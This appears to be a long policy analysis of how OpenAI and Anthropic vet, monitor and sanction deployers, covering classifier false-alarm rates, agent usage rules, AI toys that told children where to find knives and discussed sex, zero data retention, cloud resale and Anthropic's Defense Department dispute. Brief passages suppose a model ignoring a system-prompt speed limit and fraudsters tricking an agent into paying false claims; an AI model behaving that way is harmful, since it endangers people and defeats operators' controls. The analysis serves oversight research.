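### OpenAI's reasons

The spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company ended the review because its monitoring had "significantly improved" over the past year and because "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". In the November notice, the company had also cited the friction the review caused for developers.

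Some public evidence supports the claim about monitoring. Adler says the content filter was "really, really inaccurate" when he arrived, and that he could improve it just by adjusting how confident it had to be before it flagged anything. He later worked on a new filter and then on the Moderation endpoint, a service that checks whether text is sexual, hateful or violent or promotes self-harm. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced the endpoint in August 2022, three months before registration ended. Deployers could use it for free on anything that OpenAI's API generated.

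The team's technical paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), helps explain why OpenAI had to wait for a tool like this. Harmful text is rare. Of the user prompts the team sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Public datasets were a poor substitute because the requests OpenAI received were usually much longer and often contained worked examples. The team therefore ran its latest classifier on live traffic, selected the cases scored as likely to be harmful and those with the most uncertain scores, had people label them, and retrained the classifier. This yielded up to 22 times as many harmful examples in the rare categories. Live applications thus supplied data that OpenAI needed to monitor them and could not have obtained from request forms.

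Still, the endpoint covered only a few kinds of content. In its March 2022 account of misuse, OpenAI had singled out spam for dubious medical products, which is not sexual, hateful or violent. OpenAI presumably had other ways of finding spammers, but its announcements included no figures on how much misuse any of its methods caught, or how that compared with what the review had caught.

The March account gives reasons both for and against ending the review. By then OpenAI knew that it had guessed wrong about how people would misuse GPT-3, and that its limits on output length had done little good. It had adapted its detection to the cases that turned up in live use. A review form based on wrong guesses is a weak safeguard, and rewriting it helps only with later applicants. But OpenAI also wrote that individual outputs were difficult to classify reliably, and that every stage of intervention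 has limitations, so a provider needs several. That is a reason to improve the review and keep it alongside monitoring, but within eight months OpenAI had removed it.

Better models also made some of the review less necessary. Adler says that deployers once had to add a content filter and deal with whatever it flagged, but OpenAI later built more of the safe behaviour into the models themselves. Checking that a deployer had installed a filter was one of the more useful things a reviewer did in 2021, and it matters less if the model refuses the request itself.

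The complaints about friction were justified. OpenAI had aimed to answer within two business days, but the developer on the forum had waited nearly two months. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to reduce friction. TechCrunch noted that the company was under pressure to make money after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and that automation would let it admit more applications with less work for its review staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TechCrunch that one of the company's biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers". The safety reasons may still have been sincere, but OpenAI would have wanted to drop the review even if monitoring had been only about as good as the review.

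### What an approval rate shows

The argument from the approval rate is weaker than it seems. In a hypothetical case, deployers submit 10,000 applications, 200 of them harmful. Reviewers stop 160 of the harmful applications and wrongly reject 98 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Rejected | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

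These reviewers approve 97.4% of applications, an overwhelming majority, and stop four-fifths of the harmful ones. If they had instead rejected 258 applications at random, the approval rate would be the same, but they would have stopped only about five harmful applications. The rate mostly reflects how rare harmful applications are, and readers cannot use it to tell a good review from a useless one.

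Markov and colleagues at OpenAI had run into this problem when they audited the people labelling their data. The rate at which labellers and auditors agreed was a poor measure of quality because nearly all the text was harmless, so a labeller could score very well while missing most of the harmful text. They switched to auditing samples of text that a labeller had marked as harmful or that the classifier had rated as probably harmful. The equivalent for the review would have been to look closely at the rejected applications and at approved ones that later caused trouble.

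A review can also do good without a final rejection. The OpenAI employee told jkane that the company gave feedback on refusals so that deployers could fix their products. If 100 of the 160 harmful applications in the example came back with proper safeguards and were approved, the approval rate would rise to 98.4%, and review would appear less necessary even though reviewers had helped fix those products. The rate also excludes products that nobody submitted because the rules plainly forbade them.

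A better test is to compare the harm a review prevents with the good it gets in the way of. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since nearly any attempt to stop bad uses of AI hinders some good ones, and they propose estimating it as the product of two ratios:

- The value ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the legitimate uses. In the example it is 200/9,800 × *h*, where *h* is the harm done by an average harmful application divided by the benefit of an average harmless one.
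- The targetedness ratio measures how much harder the intervention hits misuse than use. The reviewers catch 80% of harmful applications and 1% of harmless ones, and a rejection stops either kind completely, so the ratio is 80.

The product is about 1.6*h*, which exceeds 1 whenever *h* is above roughly 0.6. Above that point, the harm the review prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys. By this measure, the imaginary review is worth having even if a harmful application does somewhat less harm than a typical application does good.

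However, that calculation leaves out the wait for review. Suppose waiting reduces the value of each of the 9,702 harmless applications that get through by just 1%. The total loss is then the value of 97 applications, about as much as is lost to all the wrongful rejections, and *h* now has to exceed 1.2. A small company could lose far more than 1% from a two-month wait. Friction was therefore a much better reason than the approval rate for ending the review, and it would have been a good reason even if the reviewers had been excellent.

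### Whether monitoring could do the same work

Defenders of OpenAI's decision can accept all of this and reply that monitoring might catch the same 160 applications for less money, with nobody waiting in a queue. It might also catch some of the 40 that the reviewers missed, because it examines what an application does rather than what the deployer said it would do. Anderljung and Hazell argue more generally that restrictions on access are often blunt because they come long before any harm, whereas a later intervention can take into account what someone has produced with a model and how they used it. OpenAI's record with GPT-3 offers some support for this view, since the company credited a monitoring system, not a review, with discovering what players were typing into AI Dungeon.

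The reply is reasonable, but it depends on how quickly monitoring works. If monitoring takes 30 days to find each of the 160 applications, they will have run for a combined 4,800 days that the review would have prevented. For most spam, that may be acceptable in exchange for letting 98 harmless products exist and thousands of others launch sooner. It is harder to accept for an application that encourages vulnerable people to hurt themselves. Anderljung and Hazell also think restrictions on access become more attractive as the possible harm grows and when later measures work badly.

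Some faults also don't show up in the traffic until someone exploits them. A reviewer could notice a missing rate limit on the form, but the application's traffic would look normal until a spammer started using it. Low rates of detected misuse don't show that the review was unnecessary either. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, told Axios in November 2021 that the rate the company had identified was "really, really low", but that rate excluded misuse OpenAI hadn't found, and the review was still keeping some applications out at the time.

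Monitoring clearly copes better than review with large numbers of applications. In March 2021, OpenAI said that it reviewed every application. About 300 were live at the time, but tens of thousands of developers were already building on the platform. If one in ten of 20,000 developers had launched a single product, reviewers would have had 2,000 more applications to check, over six times the number then live, as well as every new feature of the existing ones. The models were also getting cheaper. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost a tenth as much as its existing GPT-3.5 models, so many more products became worth building.

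The first customer named in that announcement was Snap, which had just introduced My AI, a "friendly, customizable chatbot" for Snapchat subscribers. Two years earlier, OpenAI had allowed chatbots for general friendship only if they met a "very high bar". One product in an app with 750 million monthly users could do more harm than thousands of hobby projects, and reviewing it would have taken very little staff time. The growing number of applications made it impractical to review them all, but OpenAI could have kept reviewing the largest and riskiest, and it had already sorted applications into categories in June 2022. Instead, it dropped the requirement for all applications, and today it requires advance approval only for certain kinds of customer and use.

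## Usage policies for agents and how breaches are found

Most deployers can now launch an agent without showing it to the model's provider. They agree to a usage policy instead, and the provider relies on monitoring, and sometimes on outsiders, to learn whether they follow it. Anthropic's new policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's new policy took effect on 20 November.

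### When a human has to be involved

OpenAI forbids deployers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers any step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI lists twelve sensitive areas, including housing, employment, insurance, medicine, migration and critical infrastructure. It introduces the list with "such as", so the rule may also cover other areas.

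OpenAI now writes "actions" where it wrote "decisions" a year earlier, and it also mentions transactions and submissions in the new rule. This wording suits agents, which act as well as make recommendations. If a landlord decides to evict a tenant and an agent sends the notice, the agent has arguably made no decision, but it has taken an action that affects someone's housing. OpenAI does not define human review. The landlord could argue that deciding on the eviction was the review, and a large letting company might argue that a clerk who approves 300 notices an hour is reviewing them.

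Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for recommendations about particular individuals in eleven areas, including medical treatment, credit, hiring and public benefits. Before such a recommendation reaches the individual, or anyone acts on it, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. A clerk with 300 notices an hour would probably not be reviewing them meaningfully. The reviewer also needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The deployer must tell the individual that AI was involved.

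Compliance can take a lot of time. If an employer's agent screens 2,000 job applications and recommends rejecting 1,950, a recruiter who spends two minutes on each rejection needs 65 hours to review them all. An employer that bought the agent to save that time has a strong motive to let someone approve the rejections without reviewing them.

Anthropic exempts several kinds of action from review. An agent may carry out a decision a person has already made, so the landlord's agent could send the notice. It may also apply a fixed formula, or handle business that does not involve advising or deciding about a specific individual. Where the law allows, it may make some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person concerned. For example, an insurer's agent assessing a $900 claim can pay it at once if it concludes that the insurer should pay in full, but if it would pay $600 or nothing, a qualified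 person must review the decision first. OpenAI's policy has no such exemption, although an insurer might argue that paying a claim in full is not a high-stakes action.

The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to protect claimants, and Anthropic says its high-risk requirements are meant to protect individuals. But they do little to protect the insurer, because if fraudsters tricked an agent into paying a thousand false claims, none of those payments would have required a reviewer.

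Anthropic has a separate rule for machines that act on the model's output without human approval and could, for example, move through a space where people are present, crush someone's hand or give a patient a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The machine or a separate controller must enforce any safety limits, such as those on speed, force, temperature or dose, regardless of the model's output.

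If the wholesaler from the earlier example put a model in charge of a forklift, a line in the system prompt such as "never exceed 8 km/h" would not satisfy this rule, because the model might ignore it, but a motor controller that caps the forklift's speed would. Anthropic requires this kind of enforcement for the forklift but not for the restocking agent's limit of $5,000 a day.

### Limits on goals, time and money

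Only two sentences of Anthropic's policy deal specifically with agentic use. The first requires agents to comply with the rest of the policy. The second makes the deployer responsible for what its agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. The second sentence prevents a deployer from blaming the model for a purchase or an email that broke the rules, but it gives no guidance on configuring an agent.

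Anthropic also publishes a help article, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which as of July 2026 gave examples of banned uses under four headings: surveillance, harmful content, large-scale abuse and unauthorised access. Deployers may not use agents to flood a crisis helpline, manipulate an online poll, farm clicks, or use stored credentials to get into another person's account without permission. These examples prohibit particular actions and set no limit on an agent's capabilities.

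Some summaries credit Anthropic with a stricter rule. The title of ConductAtlas' *Agentic AI Minimal Footprint and Human Oversight Requirements* implies that deployers must keep an agent's access and resources to a minimum. But the clause ConductAtlas quotes, from an earlier 2026 version of the policy, requires only that agents comply with the policy and points to the help article for examples. ConductAtlas warns that enforcement depends on each deployer's implementation, but that clause, the article and the November policy contain no minimal-footprint rule to implement.

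OpenAI's policy has no such rule either. The two companies compare as follows on the limits that would make an agent a bounded one:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Bans harmful purposes, but a lawful goal can be as broad as the deployer likes | The same |
| Running time | No limit | No limit, but someone must be able to stop dangerous machinery |
| Spending | No cap, but a person must review high-stakes transactions in sensitive areas | No cap, but no fraudulent or unauthorised transactions |
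| Acquiring money, accounts or computing power | No cap, but no fraud or breaking into systems | No cap, but no fraud, breaking into systems or using several accounts to avoid detection |

An online retailer could therefore tell an agent to increase profits, give it access to the company's bank account, let it rent servers, and set no end date. The agent would need a person's approval to hire someone, since both companies count employment as a sensitive area, but not to spend all the money in the account on advertising. Similarly, the wholesaler could remove its restocking agent's $5,000 cap and the requirement that the manager approve new suppliers, and still comply with both policies.

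OpenAI also restricts what people can use its own ChatGPT agent for. As of July 2026, its rules barred illegal and harmful activities, and automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

A provider could require each deployer to set its own spending limit and stopping point for an agent, and to enforce them outside the model. Anthropic's rule for machines already works much like this, since Anthropic does not choose the forklift's top speed. There are decent reasons for a provider not to choose the numbers itself. A budget that suits a corner shop would be too small for a supermarket, and an agent that watches a server for faults is supposed to run for months. A deployer already wants a spending cap because it loses its own money when it overspends, but others can lose money too. A supplier that fills three hundred mistaken orders may have trouble getting paid for them.

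### From a flagged request to a closed account

Enforcement usually starts with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories such as "probably phishing" and "probably harmless". OpenAI says it runs classifiers on API traffic. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, as well as real-time safeguards that can block a response before it reaches the deployer's software. Anthropic says a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

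That caution is justified, because harmful requests are so rare that even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. At the 0.04% rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, a million requests contain 400 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else flags 360 harmful requests and 4,998 harmless ones, so fewer than 7% of its flags are correct. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.05%, it would still flag about 500 harmless requests, more than the 360 harmful ones it catches.

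A provider therefore has reason to look at patterns across an account before acting on a flag. With the first of these classifiers, an innocent deployer sending 1,000 requests a day would get about five flags a day by chance. Two hundred flags a day would need an explanation, which might be that the deployer runs a suicide-prevention service. The surest way to find out is for someone to read the requests, but this is possible only if the provider has stored them, and it does not store requests from customers with zero data retention.

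Patterns matter even more with agents, because their individual steps can all be harmless. Anthropic's help article includes click farming and bulk reporting of other users among its examples of abuse. A request that results in one "like" on a social network breaks no rule, and there is no reason for a classifier to flag it. Ten thousand such requests from one account may be a click farm, but only a system that counts across requests will detect it.

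Safety identifiers, the end-user codes that OpenAI briefly required in 2022, can narrow a provider's search within an account to one person. Only the deployer can match the code to a customer, so the provider never learns the person's name but can ask the deployer to deal with them.

The identifiers suit chatbots better than agents because they are meant to distinguish the people behind requests. The wholesaler's restocking agent has no end user, so its requests might all carry one code, or none, and the provider could not use the codes to separate Tuesday's run from Wednesday's. A deployer could assign a new code to each run instead of each person, which would help investigators reconstruct what one agent did.

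#### Sanctions and appeals

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the deployer, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the deployer's access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) set a higher threshold, reserving sanctions for cases in which the company learned of a violation. Acting on suspicion is faster, which is valuable when an agent is sending a phishing email every second, but more innocent deployers will temporarily lose access.

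Throttling, which limits how fast a customer can send requests, suits agents well. It reduces the harm an agent can do in an hour and gives the provider time to investigate, without stopping a product that may not have broken any rules. Suspension is riskier because it can interrupt an agent halfway through a job. Anthropic requires machinery to hold a safe state when it loses its connection, so the company can cut off a forklift's owner without causing an accident. Neither company requires software agents to fail safely. An agent that books travel, for example, would leave a customer stranded if it lost access after cancelling the old flight and before booking the new one.

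OpenAI warns that deployers who break its rules may lose access or face other penalties. It also reserves the right to withhold access, even without a breach, where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Deployers can appeal, and OpenAI promises to "work to make things right" if it has made a mistake. Its policy sets no deadline for deciding an appeal, however, and a deployer whose whole product depends on one model may have nothing to sell in the meantime. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages also include one on warnings and appeals.

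OpenAI has also ended a contract because it expected breaches. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced on 28 August 2026 that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and cited a contract that Twitter broke after Elon Musk bought the company. It proposed to cut off access on 12 November, 76 days later, which it said was the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI may well be right about the risk, but Musk's companies also compete with it in selling AI models, and other deployers cannot easily tell how much of the decision was about compliance.

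Neither policy gives figures for warnings, suspensions or successful appeals, so the policies do not show how often deployers that break the rules are caught or how often innocent ones lose access.

The requirement for human review is particularly hard to enforce by these methods. A request to rank job applicants looks the same whether a recruiter then studies the ranking for 65 hours or clicks through it in ten minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic could ask employers for records of how long reviewers took and how often they changed a recommendation, though neither company's policy requires deployers to supply them. If a reviewer changed none of 1,950 rejections, the provider would at least have reason to ask how they were reviewed.

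### Chatbots in children's toys

The same policies and enforcement apply to companies that put chatbots in toys. A typical AI toy sends what a child says over the internet to a model company, which sends back a reply. The toys are much simpler than most agents, but they are a good test of what providers notice, because outsiders have bought them, talked to them and published the results. The children who use them, some of whom are three years old, are also unlikely to complain to a model provider.

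#### FoloToy's bear

In November 2025, the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), its 40th annual report on dangerous toys. PIRG had tested four toys with chatbots in them and found that some would discuss sexually explicit topics at length and suggest where a child could find matches or knives. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy and running on an OpenAI model. According to Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Kumma explained how to light a fire, advised on where to find pills and talked about sexual role play between teachers and students.

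OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company's rules applied to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them", in a story carried by Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, as *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

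OpenAI acted quickly once it knew about the breach. The timing suggests that PIRG's report prompted the suspension, and OpenAI's public explanation does not mention any earlier warning from its own monitoring. If few people besides PIRG's researchers asked the teddy bear about sexual fetishes, a classifier would have had very little traffic to flag, so the apparent lack of a warning may reflect less badly on OpenAI.

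The advice about knives is harder to detect, because a list of the places where people keep kitchen knives is harmless when an adult asks for it but dangerous when a stuffed animal recites it to a four-year-old. A classifier that examines only the list cannot distinguish these cases, because the list doesn't show that the product is a toy. The system prompt may reveal this, for example by telling the model to talk like a friendly bear, but a provider that asked about the product at sign-up would not have to infer it.

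OpenAI's current policy also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define it. OpenAI probably doesn't mean to ban testing a shop-bought toy by talking to it. Still, a provider that learns of breaches from outside testers has an interest in stating clearly which tests it allows.

#### PIRG signs up as a toy company

PIRG next looked at how toymakers get access to models. For its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, its researchers applied for developer accounts as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Most providers asked applicants for an email address and a credit card, and had them tick a box to accept the terms.

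Press accounts differ slightly on which companies failed to vet the customer. Landymore lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as having asked "no substantive vetting questions". NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, an adapted copy of an NBC News report, gives the same list without Meta. According to both, Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on each of three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time. The copy of NBC's report identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

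Anthropic was the one company that asked about children, but it did not prevent PIRG from building the bear. It allows products for minors if the deployer follows additional guidelines, so an honest "yes" would not have been a reason to refuse. Anthropic could still have used the question to show those guidelines to the people who needed them, but NBC found that developers who registered as individuals instead of organisations never saw them.

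PIRG tested only sign-up. No child used the simulated bear, and a provider might have noticed a real toy later from its traffic. But sign-up used to be only the first step. Under OpenAI's 2021 rules, PIRG AI Toy Inc. would have had to state who its end users were and submit a video of the bear handling an inappropriate question before launching.

R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children. A provider could then apply stricter classifiers to those accounts, which would help prevent unsafe answers such as those about kitchen knives, and test a few of the products each year. A dishonest toymaker would deny that its product was for children, but that false statement would be easier to prove than a failure to install adequate safeguards.

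Cross also thinks the providers contradict themselves. OpenAI and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18, yet OpenAI and Anthropic let other companies build products for children on the same models. The two positions are compatible if the deployer adds protections that the provider's own chatbot lacks. A reading tutor that discusses only the book a child is reading could be suitable for a seven-year-old even if ChatGPT is not. But only those protections justify the exception, and the provider has not checked that they exist. OpenAI says keeping minors safe is the toymakers' responsibility.

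Google has a stricter rule, but it seems to have worked no better. The company prohibits developers from using its AI in products directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. PIRG found five toys whose makers claimed to use Google's models, and more than 20 whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's. Some of these claims are doubtful, since a few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or named both companies. PIRG's own bear is firmer evidence because the platforms it ran on are known.

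#### Finding out which model a toy uses

FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models when PIRG prepared its March report. When PIRG asked, OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

FoloToy may have been lying about the model. Landymore suggests that it could also have opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's downloadable models, though its claim would then still be false because GPT-5.1 is not one of them. FoloToy might also have bought access from a reseller, in which case OpenAI would see the reseller's account. OpenAI's and FoloToy's statements could therefore both be true if OpenAI closed every account it knew to be FoloToy's and the toys kept using GPT-5.1 through an account it had not linked to FoloToy.

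In December 2025, Ars Technica had looked into a similar case, a plastic bunny made by Alilo that also talked about sex. OpenAI told the site that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had not seen API activity from Alilo's domain, and was investigating whether the company was using its API. A domain is weak evidence of who is using an API, because a contractor could have built the chatbot and registered the account under its own name. PIRG's experience suggests that nobody would have asked the contractor what the account was for.

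A provider could identify the account behind the toy by buying one, saying something distinctive to it, such as a sentence about a purple walrus in Antwerp, and then searching its own traffic for those words. Such a search seems plausible, since Jason Rohrer claimed in 2021 that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name of his chatbot, Samantha. It would fail if the provider was not storing that account's requests, or if the toymaker had altered the text before it reached the provider. But it would cost very little and would work whatever name was on the account.

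#### A year later

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, which Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises. This time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's bunny failed again, giving advice on padded cuffs and safe words, and also told researchers where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags. A $120 panda from GoLabs listed ten places to find knives.

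Two toys are too few to show whether OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy explains the difference between Kumma and the bunny. Both toys had bad publicity in 2025, and Alilo, the bunny's maker, said that December that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Only FoloToy, Kumma's maker, is known to have lost its supplier. But FoloToy had also halted its own sales, which gave it a reason to fix the bear whatever OpenAI did.

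The safety filters on the bunny and the panda became less reliable as conversations went on, so both toys could have looked safe in a short demonstration before launch. Declared settings were also unreliable. Ropet, which makes a robotic pet, claimed that its "Minor Mode" stopped the toy from taking new photos, but the toy photographed a researcher while the mode was on.

On 23 November, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed that they were safe. Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands, including Alilo, GoLabs and Ropet, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon said that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Fairplay was pleased but said that Amazon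 had missed a few toys and had not made clear how it would approve toys in future. A California law will soon impose a four-year ban on selling chatbot toys for children, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

Amazon is better placed than OpenAI to run a review of this kind. It knows which products are toys because sellers list them that way, and it can test the finished toy by talking to it. It can also remove a toy from sale without knowing whose model is inside. However, a toymaker that Amazon turns away can still sell on other sites or in shops.

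## Enterprise contracts, cloud resale and negotiated exceptions

PIRG's fictional toy company got its developer accounts by ticking a box. A bank or government department can negotiate its contract instead, and may get looser rules and less monitoring.

### What a standard agreement requires

An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, from the days of DALL·E and ChatGPT Team, is a typical unnegotiated contract. By signing up, the deployer accepted OpenAI's usage policies and any other guidelines OpenAI provided in writing. The deployer was "responsible for all activities that occur under your account", including whatever end users did through its application. Under that clause, the developer of Philosopher AI would have been responsible when a stranger used it to flood Reddit with posts. The terms also forbade sending OpenAI the personal information of children under 13. The maker of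 a talking toy could hardly comply, since a young child may well tell the toy their name.

The deployer also indemnified OpenAI, agreeing to cover its costs if a third party sued over the deployer's application or the deployer's breach of the rules. If a wholesaler's restocking agent had placed three hundred mistaken orders and the supplier had sued OpenAI, the wholesaler would have had to pay OpenAI's lawyers and any damages. In return, OpenAI indemnified the deployer only against claims that OpenAI's service infringed someone's intellectual property.

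For other losses, neither side owed the other more than the deployer had paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This cap did not apply to indemnities. A wholesaler that spent $30,000 a year could therefore recover at most $30,000 from OpenAI for a failure that cost it $300,000, while its own liability for the supplier's lawsuit was unlimited.

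An indemnity gives a deployer a reason to be careful only if the deployer has something to lose. A supermarket chain could pay a large claim, but a toy company with one product might close instead. The provider also collects only after somebody has suffered a loss and sued over it.

OpenAI could suspend a deployer to prevent "a security risk or other credible risk of harm or liability", or for repeated or material violations of its policies. It promised to make reasonable efforts to give the deployer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A deployer that disagreed had to try to settle the dispute informally for up to 60 days and then go to arbitration. The contract made an exception for court orders to stop abuse of the service, which helps a provider but not a deployer trying to regain access.

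#### No right to inspect

None of the clauses on use, confidentiality, security, termination or liability gave OpenAI a right to inspect the deployer's application or see its code. The contractual basis for monitoring was OpenAI's right to use API requests and responses to enforce its policies. A deployer had to preserve and share other relevant content only if it wanted OpenAI to defend it against a copyright claim.

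A provider could write a right of inspection into its contracts. Without one, it can rely in part on its power to suspend accounts. If it suspects that an agent has no spending cap, it can ask to see the configuration, and it can suspend a deployer that refuses if it has grounds to think the agent may do harm. This works for individual suspicious accounts, but it would be a poor way to check thousands of deployers against whom the provider has no evidence.

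The agreement also treated customer content as confidential, so OpenAI could not normally disclose it to a third party unless the law required it. If its staff had noticed the three hundred orders, they could have warned the wholesaler or suspended the account, but they could not have shown the orders to the supplier's lawyers just because doing so seemed fair. Of the roles Kraakman described, the whistleblower's is the hardest to combine with a promise of confidentiality. Anthropic publicly makes one exception, saying that it reports the child sexual abuse material it detects to the authorities.

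### How long the records last

A provider with permission to read a customer's requests can do so only while it still has them. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API requests and responses for up to 30 days to investigate abuse. If a supplier complained on day 45, OpenAI would no longer have had the records to check, even if the deployer had no special terms.

Zero data retention removes even those 30 days. In 2025, each deployer needed OpenAI's approval to use it. OpenAI also offered a less strict arrangement, modified abuse monitoring, which kept customers' content out of the abuse logs but still let them use features that store data, such as saved conversations. Anthropic also agreed to zero retention with some business customers.

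Some checks still work under zero retention. Classifiers can block responses in real time, and the provider can record their results without storing the text. Anthropic kept these results for customers with zero retention. OpenAI scanned images for child sexual abuse material and could keep suspected matches for human review. A provider also knows how many requests an account sends, and when, because it has to bill for them.

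Under zero retention, the provider doesn't keep the text that would show whether a flag was right. At the earlier example's false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a bank that sends two million requests a day would set off about 10,000 false alarms a day, mixed with any real ones. The provider could ask the bank to check its own logs, which is reasonable if the bank is honest.

Banks, hospitals and law firms have the best reasons to want these terms, because they owe confidentiality to their own clients. Large ones also have the bargaining power to get them. The provider has some reason to worry less about such customers. A well-known bank is easy to identify, is regulated and can pay an indemnity, whereas a spammer is more likely to have signed up with a throwaway email address. But a large customer can also do more damage by accident. If a bank's lending agent wrongly rejects applicants without anyone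 noticing, the provider may have no record of those decisions, even though it may keep a hobbyist's chatbot conversations for a month.

### Buying through a cloud company

When a deployer buys a model through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure or Google's Vertex AI, two companies split the provider's job. The developer trained the model and wrote rules for its use, while the cloud company runs it, handles the traffic and bills the deployer.

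In 2025, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own Azure servers and monitored their use for abuse itself. OpenAI did not receive customers' prompts. Microsoft could store content for up to 30 days and its staff could review what its classifiers flagged, but approved customers could have this turned off. Amazon ran Claude and other companies' models in Bedrock accounts that the models' developers could not access, and relied on automated abuse detection. Google hosted Claude on Vertex AI.

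Anthropic's usage policy covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, but this does not give Anthropic a view of their traffic. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic advised customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI to log their own requests and responses for at least 30 days so that they could investigate misuse. It said that turning on these logs would not give Anthropic or the cloud company access to the contents. If the wholesaler bought Claude through either service, the only complete record of its restocking agent's actions might be a log that the wholesaler had chosen to keep and could delete.

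To act on a breach, the developer would usually need the cloud company, or somebody outside, to tell it that there was one. It would then depend on the cloud company again to close the account. A cloud company does have some advantages as an enforcer, since it may have done business with the customer for years and can threaten to withdraw more than one model. Whether it makes the effort is another matter, because the rules it would be enforcing are partly someone else's. (Some cloud companies ask for a description of the intended use before they grant access to certain models, which is a form of advance approval.)

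### Exceptions for governments

Large customers can also negotiate the rules themselves. Anthropic's policy allows it to "tailor use restrictions" for certain governmental customers to suit their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Without such exceptions, a defence ministry could use Claude for little beyond office work, because the public policy bans weapons development, battlefield management and tracking people without their consent.

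Ordinary safeguards can also interfere with harmless official work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A disease agency has good reasons to ask questions that a provider would prefer not to answer for unknown users. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order also contains an unusually detailed account of how a military customer used a commercial provider's model.

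The customer was the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. From March 2025, it used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

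Anthropic had no way to check either of them. A safeguard in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the prompts or their scores. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The Department's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million.

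### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the autumn of 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to include similar language in every contract it used to buy AI services.

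Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats seem inconsistent, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

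Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The Department would keep using Claude for up to six months.

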